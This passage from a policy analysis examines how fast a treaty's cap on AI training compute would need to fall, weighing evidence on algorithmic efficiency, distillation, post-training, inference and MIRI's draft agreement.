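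As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6× of this, better algorithms for 5×, better use of the chips for 2.5× and better data for 8×. A cap set in FLOP has to offset only the gains from algorithms and data, because cheaper hardware and better use of the chips don't reduce the number of operations. By these estimates, algorithms and data together reduced the operations needed 40-fold, or 1.7× a year.

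One reply to Byrnes lists 15 techniques from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach's team never tested. Gundlach answered that most of them came after 2023, the last year the study covers. Another reply doubts that the older estimate makes the mistake. After 2018 its data include many models of different sizes from the same years, so the formula can in principle separate the effect of time from that of compute, but the results are very noisy because the largest models are usually also the newest.

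*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) draws on a public contest in which entrants train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The contest holds the training data constant. Its results, combined with older records, imply that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026.

| Evidence at a small, fixed scale | Does it include better data? | Yearly factor |
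|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin*, held at 10^18 FLOP, 2012–2023 | No | 1.6 |
| Gundlach's speed contest, 2019–2026 | No | 1.6 |
| Patel and Han, whole recipes compared, 2019–2025 | Yes | 1.6 |
| Byrnes's guess for nanochat, 2019–2026 | Yes | 1.7 |

The agreement is partly luck, since two of these figures include better data and two don't. Gundlach calls the match between the first two "suspiciously close", and thinks that adding better data would raise the contest's figure to about 2.2. The first figure also depends on the dates. It spreads a 155-fold gain over eleven years, whereas *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, spreads the same gain over eight and gets a doubling every 13 months, or 1.9× a year. The four figures are reasonable evidence that the compute needed to pretrain from scratch at a small, fixed scale falls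 by less than threefold a year, but they don't count reasoning training or distillation from stronger models, which a developer under a cap could also use.

### Catch-up rate or frontier rate?

The cap should fall at the catch-up rate if it is meant to freeze capabilities at a level some model has already reached, because developers know that the level is attainable, often know roughly how someone reached it, and may be able to use the model that reached it to train their own. It should fall at the frontier rate if it is meant to keep models below a danger line that none has reached, because developers then have none of these advantages.

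The two rates can differ a lot. Mertens and colleagues looked at a low score on MMLU-Pro that models first reached in January 2023. By early 2025, the least compute a major developer had used to reach it had fallen 50-fold, or about 6× a year. With small developers included, it had fallen almost 8,000-fold, or about 60× a year. At the frontier, they attribute 80–90% of performance to the amount of compute, which grew about 5,000-fold.

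That doesn't settle the frontier rate, because their formula assigns the same efficiency gain to every model released in the same period and so can't show whether methods improve more slowly at the frontier. The best model in their data is GPT-4.5, which was unusually large and, by their own estimate, inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains at Anthropic points the other way and covers a later period. The frontier rate may well be lower than the catch-up rate, but nobody has shown by how much.

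The choice of rate matters for MIRI's draft, which is meant to prevent dangerous models but sets its cap below the frontier. Suppose the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP, the best existing model took 10^26, and a dangerous one would take 10^27 with today's methods. At a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, models trained under the cap would match the best existing model after 1.7 years, but at a frontier rate of 3-fold a year they would take 6.3 years to become dangerous. Since the draft lets people keep using existing models, preventing dangerous ones matters more to its purpose than preventing a match with the best existing model. Lowering the cap 16-fold a year would be much stricter than that purpose requires.

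This reasoning fails once anyone has a dangerous model. A government might train one in secret, or a company might already have one when the treaty takes effect. If others steal or copy it, they can use it to train their own models, and the faster catch-up rate applies. Had that happened on the first day in this example, the 10^24 cap would have lasted 2.5 years instead of 6.3. A treaty that relies on the frontier rate therefore needs a way to switch to the catch-up rate quickly.

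### Old models as teachers

Catch-up rates may be a poor guide to progress under a freeze, because they come from years in which the teacher models kept improving. In Byrnes's example, one developer distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and a later developer distils the stronger Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The two students might perform equally well, because the better teacher makes up for the smaller student. Under an effective freeze there would be no better teacher, so this source of progress should mostly end.

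Distillation from old models then looks more like a one-time reduction in training compute than a yearly rate. If the reduction is 30-fold, as with DistilBERT, the cap has to start 30 times lower and can then fall at the rate of the remaining improvements. If a treaty body included the reduction in the yearly rate, the cap would be too high at first and eventually too low.

A treaty could also count the teacher's compute towards the student's total. Any student of a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would then exceed a cap of 10^24, so distillation would no longer be a low-compute way around the cap. But inspectors would have to establish where the training data came from. Text written by old models is already all over the internet, and developers can collect it without meaning to.

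The assumption that the saving happens only once could also fail. Companies may hold unreleased models that are better teachers than any released model, and distillation methods can improve even when the teachers don't. An old model can also write new practice problems, check the answers and filter training data. A freeze would slow these gains but not end them immediately.

### Does a low cap slow the fall?

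If better algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, a rate of progress measured while runs were growing is too high for runs that a treaty holds at or below 10^24 FLOP. Forethought argues that much of the threefold yearly fall cited in MIRI's draft, in the compute needed to reach a given capability, depended on bigger runs. If so, a fixed limit would last longer than MIRI supposes, and the case for banning research into better algorithms would be weaker.

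If growing compute alone produced an apparent gain of 1.63× a year, a rough correction is to divide the 2024 estimate of 2.8× a year by 1.63, which leaves 1.7×. At that rate, the cap would have to fall about fivefold over three years, compared with 22-fold at the original rate.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality adds nothing once it exceeds the amount of compute. If a treaty fixed the compute, capability would rise until the algorithms caught up with it and then stop, even if people kept inventing better algorithms. A cap set with enough margin would then never have to fall. The real world is much more complicated, but the model shows why past progress, made while compute was growing, is a poor guide to progress under a cap.

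But this correction applies only to estimates that reach back to LSTMs. Scher's data start in 2023, when every leading language model was already a transformer, and many of the models that set the lowest compute figures were trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, took 7 × 10^23. Whatever made these models efficient works below MIRI's cap. Scale dependence can help explain why the 2012–2023 rate was 3 instead of 2, but it can't reduce a catch-up rate of 16 to 2.

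The gains from newer methods may depend on scale as well. Forethought points to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach's team credited them with a constant twofold saving, but two other studies found savings that grow with compute, one reporting 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20. Both scales are well below a cap of 10^24 FLOP, so a developer under that cap would already get most of the savings, which would shrink only as the cap fell. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too few suitable models to test whether recent gains in general depend on scale.

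Some gains instead favour small models. Careful data filtering is probably one of them, and Patel and Han suggest that this is because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering stopped helping once there was enough compute. In Gundlach's speed contest, too, the improvements were slightly larger for the smaller models. Some of these improvements work only at one model size, which would make them useless to a company that trains a bigger model every year. But under a cap, every developer would be working at the same size, so they would remain useful until the cap changed.

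## Should gains from post-training and longer inference count?

Developers can still make a model much better after pretraining it under the cap, by fine-tuning it, teaching it to use tools or letting it run for longer on each question. Negotiators therefore have to decide whether post-training compute counts towards the cap, whether better post-training methods should make the cap fall faster, and whether to account for gains from longer inference at all.

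### How much compute goes into post-training?

If post-training takes a share s of a run's training compute, a cap that counts only pretraining allows runs of up to 1/(1 − s) times the intended limit. That is 1.25 times the limit at the 20% share that Erben and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek-R1, twice the limit at 50%, and ten times at 90%.

Outsiders have estimated that post-training takes a fairly small share of training compute. Scher, whose data end in September 2025, believed that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of models, with Grok 4 an exception. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which Ho wrote with Arden Berg in 2025, estimates that OpenAI's early reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models they were based on.

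The share of training compute that leading companies now use for post-training is not public. Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI found too little data to say how fast post-training compute was growing, though it has probably grown a lot. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Anthropic's figure of under 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning but doesn't separate it out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how AI developers allocate their compute. A treaty body would need that information split by stage of training.

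Whatever post-training's share of training compute is now, it would rise if the cap exempted post-training. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, and a compute cap that ignores post-training would do the same. A developer could pretrain up to the cap and then use ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning. So post-training compute should count towards the cap, even if leaving it out would have made little difference in 2024.

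### What single techniques were worth

Some post-training techniques use hardly any compute but improve a model a great deal, so counting their operations doesn't settle how fast the cap should fall. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to express these gains in training compute. Suppose a technique raises the score of a model trained with C FLOP. If a model without the technique would have needed C′ FLOP of training to reach the same score, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

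These estimates of the gains come from published results rather than new experiments, and they are often only lower bounds. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each school maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy of the model picked the most promising one. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that gave its answers directly. The bigger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase in training compute.

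| Technique | Gain in training compute | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20× | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9× | None | 10× |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | Over 26× | 0.05% | 200× |
| Running the model as an agent that tests and revises its code | Over 10× | None | About 80× |
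| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5× in science, over 67× in maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10× | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Ho summarizes the gain from a single technique as usually 5× to 30×. These results are old, and developers have since built many of the techniques into their finished models. If a treaty body bases its starting cap on a recent model, it has already counted the gains from those techniques.

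The figures also overstate the typical gain, because researchers tend to report the tests on which their technique does well. A huge gain can also mean only that extra training compute hardly helps on that test. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, the gain was over 3,900-fold as measured by human raters' preferences, but many standard language tests showed no gain.

Multiplying the gains together would be a mistake. Five tenfold gains would multiply to 100,000-fold, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^19 to offset them. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is much smaller than the product, because techniques that help with the same task overlap. They found too few studies that tested techniques both separately and together to estimate how much smaller.

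### The tenfold gain from reasoning models

Reasoning models appeared after that survey. Their gain was about as large as those from many earlier post-training techniques, but it probably applied to a wider range of tasks. To measure it, Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute. They used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match the score of o1, its reasoning successor, and divided that by the compute GPT-4o probably took. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about ninefold.

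Repeating this with two sets of maths problems and other pairs of models gave results from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The reasoning models took up to 20% more training compute, so the net saving is roughly 8×.

For Anthropic's models, they had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. That now looks like a good guess, because Anthropic's loss figures for the two models are nearly identical.

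Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without long reasoning, so the effects of better training and longer thinking can be separated. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would split into roughly 3.2× from each (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). The separation is imperfect because, even with long reasoning switched off, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older model. Switching long reasoning on multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20.

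The gain was also uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI looked at showed essentially no improvement, and models got little better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. They improved most in maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer and so reward the model automatically. The faster progress since 2024 may likewise not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*.

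### A single jump or a yearly gain?

A treaty body that accepts the tenfold figure still has to decide whether to make one extra cut in the cap or to raise g, the yearly rate.

The best-known guess at the yearly gain from post-training is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A footnote, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, splits the yearly progress of frontier models into 4.2× from more compute, 2.8× from better algorithms and 3× from post-training enhancements, or about 35× in total. A cap stops the growth in compute, which would leave g at 2.8 × 3, or 8.4. But Anthropic called the post-training figure an "informal estimate", and Ho points out that Anthropic gave no reasoning for it.

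The table below starts from a cap of 10^24 FLOP and assumes that pretraining methods improve threefold a year. It compares a single tenfold post-training gain, some time in the first year, with a threefold gain every year.

| Years | Cap with no post-training gain | Cap with one tenfold jump | Cap with 3× a year from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
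| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.1 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^19 |

For about the first two years, the single jump requires a lower cap than the yearly gain. After five years, the yearly gain requires a cap 24 times lower than the jump.

Mistaking a one-time gain for a yearly one, or the reverse, would set the cap far too low or too high. In the year of the jump, the compute needed for the target falls 30-fold, threefold from the yearly trend times tenfold from the jump. If the treaty body assumed a 30-fold fall every year, its cap would be 100 times too low two years later. If post-training improved threefold every year but the treaty body treated the first year's gain as a one-off, the cap would be nine times too high after two more years.

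Shah and Scher disagreed partly about this question. Shah thought Scher's rates were too high for several reasons, including that later models were more likely to have had reasoning training. Scher answered that adopting a better method, as the field did with the transformer, is algorithmic progress. That's true, but the field can only switch to reasoning models once, and a treaty body wants to know next year's rate.

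Correcting for reasoning training and longer thinking can make a large difference. Scher's line for an index score of 20 runs from March 2023 to July 2025 and falls 8.6-fold a year. If they account for one tenfold saving over those 2.3 years, the remaining improvement is only about 3.2× a year. But the switch to reasoning can't explain why the lines for scores of 35 and 40 fall by 26× and 17× a year, because those lines begin on the day DeepSeek released R1 and so probably start with a reasoning model.

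Some techniques have little room for improvement. Davidson and colleagues give the example of having a model answer a question many times and submitting the most common answer, because it is hard to think of a much better way to do that. Tools, agents and training data leave more room. One team improved the method of picking the best solution by training the picker to check each step instead of only the final answer, which gave a further eightfold gain on a maths test.

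Reasoning training also seems to have had plenty of room for further gains. Ho and Berg expected high returns for at least another year because the method was so new. The best score on Epoch AI's index also kept rising faster for about two years after April 2024, which a single jump wouldn't explain. But part of that rise came from extra compute for reinforcement learning, which a cap on total training compute would have limited.

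Over the long run, separate jumps in efficiency average out to a yearly rate. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's Amodei as saying that leading companies regularly find ways to multiply the value of their compute, often by about 1.2×, sometimes by 2× and occasionally by 10×. Six improvements of 1.2× triple efficiency. One of 10× every three years averages 2.2× a year, but if it arrives at the start of the three years, a cap that falls at the average rate is nearly ten times too high at first. It would be better to include the small, frequent improvements in the yearly rate and cut the cap separately whenever a big one appears.

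Ho's best guess of 10× a year already includes post-training. Multiplying it by Anthropic's 3× would count the same gains twice.

### Buying ability with inference

Longer inference can replace a surprising amount of training. The survey by Davidson and colleagues gives the example of AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems. A version with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidate programs per problem did better than one with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. The smaller one needs about a thirtieth of the compute per program, so generating a thousand times as many took only about 33 times as much inference compute in total.

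A developer under a cap might be glad to make up for less training compute by using more at inference, generating many attempts and keeping the best. This works best where a computer can reject the bad attempts, as AlphaCode did by running its programs on sample tests. It doesn't help much with essays if nobody can tell which one is best.

Published efficiency rates include a lot of this substitution of inference compute for training compute. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 when it reasoned at length and 41 when it didn't, with the same training compute. Scher also compared two Alibaba models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen3-30B-A3B took an eleventh of the training compute but costs more to run, because it uses many more tokens at a similar price per token.

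Scher didn't think longer inference mattered much for catastrophic risk, because a single task costs so little. In one study, language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 per success. Someone who wants to do serious harm can afford that many times over, so whether a model can do the task at all matters more than how long it has to run.

Longer inference on a single problem uses very little compute compared with a training run. A model that uses 30 billion parameters for every token and writes a million tokens while working on a problem needs 6 × 10^16 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. An H100 at half its top speed could do that in two minutes. About 17 million such jobs would use as much compute as one training run of 10^24 FLOP.

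Shah's objection was about what an efficiency rate is meant to measure. Training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of getting a given benefit from AI, but it no longer is, because reasoning models shift much of that cost to inference. Shah agreed that costs at today's level wouldn't matter for catastrophic tasks. But when the two discussed it, Shah thought models were still far from being able to do such tasks, and that the cost of inference did matter for the hardest economically useful work.

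Which of them is right depends on the danger. The price of inference will hardly deter an attacker who needs a pathogen design to work once. It will matter to someone who wants to run 100,000 AI researchers day and night, and a shortage of chips could stop them. But a price that deters people today may not deter them for long, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score was falling 5- to 10-fold a year.

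Governments should therefore count inference when they measure what a model can do, but not towards the training cap. If the cap is meant to keep models below a dangerous level of capability, testers should run a model for as long as a determined attacker could afford. If it is meant to freeze AI at the level of the best existing model, they should run the old and new models for the same amount of time. Otherwise a new model could appear to break the freeze only because it ran for longer.

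Inference should not normally count toward the training total, because a model could then break the cap through heavy use alone. A harmless model that answered 17 million long questions would exceed a cap of 10^24 operations, while a dangerous model that answered only one would stay within it. Inference that produces training material should count, however. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts and then learns from the ones that earn a reward, so generating them is part of training.

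### Improving models that already exist

Lowering the cap on new training runs doesn't stop people from improving old models. In the earlier example, the best model at the time of signing took 10^26 FLOP to train, and the danger line lies at ten times its effective compute. A tenfold gain from post-training would bring that model to the line, whether the cap on new models was 10^24 or 10^20 FLOP. If post-training methods improved threefold a year, the model would reach the line in about two years.

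The best models when the agreement is signed will already have had reasoning training, so the tenfold gain from 2024 can't be repeated. Only techniques they don't yet use would matter, but these may work particularly well on them, because large models often benefit more than small ones. Davidson and colleagues note that asking for step-by-step reasoning helps large models more, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. As the cap falls, new models may gain less and less from post-training, while the older, larger ones keep the full benefit.

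Some improvements, such as a better prompt or a program that turns a model into an agent, use no training compute. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch what customers do and cut off risky uses, but once it publishes the parameters, anyone with enough chips can run the model however they like, and no rule for counting training compute can prevent that.

### Choosing an accounting rule

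The simplest rule is to count the compute from every stage of a model's training toward one total. Developers then gain nothing by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But the total barely changes when a technique improves a model greatly with little compute. Teaching a model to use tools added 0.1% to its training compute and improved it more than a 20-fold increase in that compute would have. Somebody also has to keep a running total if several organisations fine-tune the same model one after another.

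This rule handles older models badly. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is already far over a cap of 10^24. If its past training counts, nobody may train it further, even to fix a dangerous flaw or adapt it for a hospital. If its past training doesn't count, its owner may use another 10^24 FLOP on a model that is already stronger than any new model the cap allows.

A separate limit on post-training deals with that problem better. MIRI's draft sets one at 10^23 FLOP, which also applies to models from before the agreement. By MIRI's figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a fifth of that was post-training, the post-training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the limit, and nobody could legally repeat it on an old model with 2025 methods. But if post-training efficiency triples every year, the same result will need less than 10^23 FLOP after 1.9 years, so this limit has to fall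 as well.

From the start, some post-training techniques would use too little compute to reach the 10^23 FLOP limit. For a model pretrained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 0.1% of pretraining compute. That is enough to train the model to use tools, or to train a copy of it to pick the best solution, if the compute these techniques need grows in proportion to pretraining compute. The limit would also forbid some harmless models. A developer who used 2 × 10^23 FLOP on pretraining and the same on reinforcement learning would break it, despite using less than half of the 10^24 FLOP allowed in total.

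A separate limit also needs a clear boundary between pretraining and post-training. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses from the published loss figures that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining on models they have already built. A developer could call a long second round of training pretraining or post-training, whichever was more convenient. A workable definition of post-training would cover any further training of a finished model, whatever the method. For new models, a single limit on compute across both stages seems better, with the separate limit kept for old models.

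Governments could instead lower the cap in advance by the amount they expect people to gain later. Davidson and colleagues recommend this kind of safety buffer for developers deciding whether to release a model, with safeguards starting at a lower level of capability than the one that causes concern. A tenfold buffer would lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 10^23. It would cover gains from prompts, agents and small fine-tuning runs that no inspector would see.

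The right size for the buffer is hard to choose. With the usual range of 5× to 30× for a single technique, the cap could be anywhere from 2 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and a buffer that is ample for science questions may be far too small for maths. The buffer lowers the cap for every developer, including those whose models nobody will ever enhance. Continued improvements in post-training would use it up, so it can replace a one-off cut but not a faster decline. It also has no effect on models that have already been trained.

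The remaining option is to limit hardware speed, the operations per second that anyone may control without supervision. This doesn't require distinguishing training from inference, and inspectors can check it by counting chips. At top speed, 16 H100s take 73 days to do 10^23 FLOP of post-training but less than 18 hours to do 10^21 FLOP, so a speed limit can't stop small fine-tuning runs either.

The same 16 chips could run at most about 23,000 of the million-token jobs described above in a day. That is plenty for one attacker but far too few to run a large population of AI researchers, so a speed limit would help most with the dangers to which Shah's point about cost applies. Serving a harmless chatbot to the public can take thousands of chips, so the limit would also prevent a company from doing that unless it could get a licence for a larger, monitored data centre. Inspectors would then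 have to check that the chips there were answering questions and not training a model.

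## Would the cap itself slow algorithmic progress?

The published efficiency rates come from a period when AI companies used more compute each year, both to train models and to test better training methods. A cap would end that growth for the largest training runs. If researchers need a lot of compute to discover better methods, this could slow them down, which would lower the efficiency rate g and allow the cap to fall more slowly. If they need only a little, g would stay roughly the same.

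### What 36 innovations took to develop

The most direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI. Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from their predecessors. For each one, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips where the paper gave enough detail.

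The experiments to develop the transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at half its top speed could repeat them all in less than a day.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these do the same arithmetic faster or spread it across more chips. They don't change the trained model, so the inventors didn't have to train one to the end, but some inventors needed a very large cluster for a short time. Developing one method for splitting a model across chips took the equivalent of about 485 H100s.

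For the other 27, the compute behind an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have fitted under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, which is less than a hundredth of MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

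The paper's appendix gives the compute used for each innovation, so the count can be repeated for other limits. It also lists 13 innovations as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced. These save time or memory but hardly change the number of operations, so they matter little for g, and the last column below leaves them out.

| Limit on the total compute behind an innovation | Innovations that fit, out of 36 | Without the mathematically equivalent ones, out of 23 |
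|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 7 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 12 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 16 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 23 |

MIRI's cap would not have blocked any of these innovations, even if it had applied to the combined compute of all the experiments behind each one. The innovation that used the most compute, training models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. But a limit of 10^21 FLOP would have blocked about two-thirds of the innovations that could lower g, a bigger effect than Barnett's "about half" suggests.

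Losing even half of these innovations would let the cap fall much more slowly. If each innovation multiplies efficiency by the same amount, halving their number reduces g to its square root. A g of 10 becomes 3.2, so the cap has to fall 32-fold over three years instead of 1,000-fold.

The study's main weakness, however, is that it counts innovations equally when they differ in value. The transformer counts as one innovation, and so does a small change to the way a network rescales its numbers. Barnett suggests that later research estimate how much compute each innovation saves.

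The amount of compute used to develop each method is also uncertain. Published papers rarely describe failed experiments, and other researchers often show that a method works in larger models only after the first paper on it. The true compute was therefore higher than Barnett's totals. But researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to use less. Barnett expects that under a tight limit they would run smaller experiments, give up on bad ideas sooner, and look for methods suited to small amounts of compute.

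If the trend continues, the median innovation that takes more than negligible compute will need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks limits around that level may then start to slow progress. That could overstate how much compute research needs, because people with bigger clusters tend to run bigger experiments.

The study covers only published pretraining methods, so it leaves out post-training and closed companies' unpublished methods. Barnett thinks post-training experiments may need less compute, which would make them harder to slow with a cap, but this could change as companies put more compute into reinforcement learning.

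### Were the most valuable innovations the expensive ones?

Henry Josephson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab studied the value of innovations, and their results are less encouraging for anyone who wants to do research with little compute. Josephson described the study in a 2025 guest article for Epoch AI. The team sorted improvements to language models into two groups. Compute-independent improvements help small models and keep helping as models grow, while compute-dependent ones do little for small models, or even harm them, and become useful only at large scale.

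They sorted the innovations partly by reading about successive models in the GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek families, and partly by experiment. They trained a reduced, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with and without particular improvements, and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. Three compute-independent improvements together cut the compute needed 3.5-fold. For compute-dependent advances, they used figures from earlier research, which put the gain from the transformer at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

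That percentage understates how useful the small-scale improvements are. Gains multiply, so 3.5× and 50× give 175×, and the 3.5× from small-scale improvements is only 2% of that total. But a yearly rate of progress depends on the logarithm of the gain, and on a log scale 3.5× is 24% of the way to 175×. If the larger gain was 10× instead of 50×, the total is 35×, and 3.5× is 35% of the way there.

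| What the cap prevents | New g if it was 3 | New g if it was 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No innovations | 3 | 10 |
| Half of them, if all are equally valuable | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| All compute-dependent ones, if these were worth 10× | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| All compute-dependent ones, if these were worth 50× | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two rows probably overstate what a cap can do. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the transformer and its derivatives, and Barnett estimates that the original transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, so its inventors could have worked under any cap that anyone is likely to propose. It took far more compute to show how much the transformer could do in large models, but a developer under a cap only needs to know what a method does in models the cap allows.

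Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs while running. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its benefits were not obvious. It later became important for large models. If all models had stayed small, people might have overlooked it, but they would have lost little, because an innovation that helps only in training runs above the cap is no use to anyone who obeys the cap.

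Josephson's own example of progress with limited hardware is DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The methods that helped most were compute-dependent. Barnett's list includes two of them, DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts, which took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to develop, and a memory-saving form of attention, which took 1.6 × 10^23. Both would have fit well under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but not under one of 10^22.

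Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hadn't slowed even though few training runs in the world were at the frontier. Josephson replied that experiments the leading companies call small now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is true, but a hundred H100s running for a week at half speed do about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Experiments of that size would be legal under MIRI's cap until it had fallen more than thirtyfold.

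The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would have allowed nearly all past pretraining research, so g should stay close to its old value. If the cap falls towards 10^22 or 10^21 FLOP and also restricts experiments, it will prevent more and more research, and g could fall too.

### Limiting single runs or all experiments

MIRI's cap applies to each training run separately. Barnett's calculation is for a stricter limit on all the operations a researcher or company may use in a period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. Governments could enforce that limit by rationing time on cloud computers or by building counters into chips.

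A limit on single training runs would leave most of a company's research compute unrestricted. With 100,000 H100s at half speed, a company can do about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day, enough for four training runs at MIRI's cap or more than 4,000 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each. If the company could no longer use those chips for one enormous run, it might run more experiments, and g could even rise.

Testing new methods would also become easier. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars. At that rate, a company has to risk about a hundred million dollars to try an idea in a run of 10^26 FLOP, so it relies on small experiments and hopes that the results carry over. Under the cap, a full-sized test would cost a million dollars, and a large company could afford hundreds of them.

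MIRI's draft narrows this gap a little. It defines a training run broadly enough to include a large-scale search over training settings, so a company could not split one search into thousands of runs. But the definition doesn't clearly cover separate experiments on different ideas.

A limit on total compute would restrict research much more. A laboratory limited to 10^21 FLOP a month would need more than eight years to develop an innovation that takes 10^23 FLOP. The effect on the whole field depends on how many allowances governments grant, because a hundred laboratories could divide the work and finish in a month. Such a limit would also interfere with a lot of harmless work unless that work were exempt.

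A chip limit would mostly have blocked methods that don't reduce the number of operations. The 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored can do 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at half speed, which would have been enough for 35 of Barnett's 36 innovations. Barnett could also estimate the speed of the hardware for 23 of them, and eight of those used more than 16 H100s' worth. All eight are ways of splitting up training or saving memory.

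### Banning the research

If limiting compute doesn't slow the search for better methods much, governments could restrict the search directly. Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would restrict research that significantly improves the training of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduces the compute needed for that training. It also covers ways of training across scattered small clusters, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. It would not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if that research doesn't advance general abilities.

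A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. People could carry on with controlled research if they let the division monitor it. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, teach or publish it. The paper calls research bans "normally a bad idea" but argues that limiting compute while algorithms keep improving would not prevent superintelligence. It also warns that somebody could find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute, which a schedule based on past rates of progress would not account for.

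The draft also limits any training run above 10^22 FLOP to a list of permitted techniques. Inspectors from both the United States and China must check the code and approve the run before it starts. A secret discovery would therefore be of little use in a legal run of that size.

This list could give the treaty body direct control over g for monitored runs. Suppose someone finds a method that halves the compute needed for a given capability. The treaty body could keep the method off the list, so that it doesn't affect those runs, or add it and halve the cap on the same day. The draft doesn't propose linking changes in the list to changes in the cap, but doing so would be much more precise than guessing next year's rate.

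The list has gaps, however. It doesn't apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP. It can cover techniques for selecting or generating data, but a developer could use an approved technique and still collect better text every year. Better data seems to account for much of past progress. The treaty body could refuse a run because of its data, but it would first have to judge how much the new data helped.

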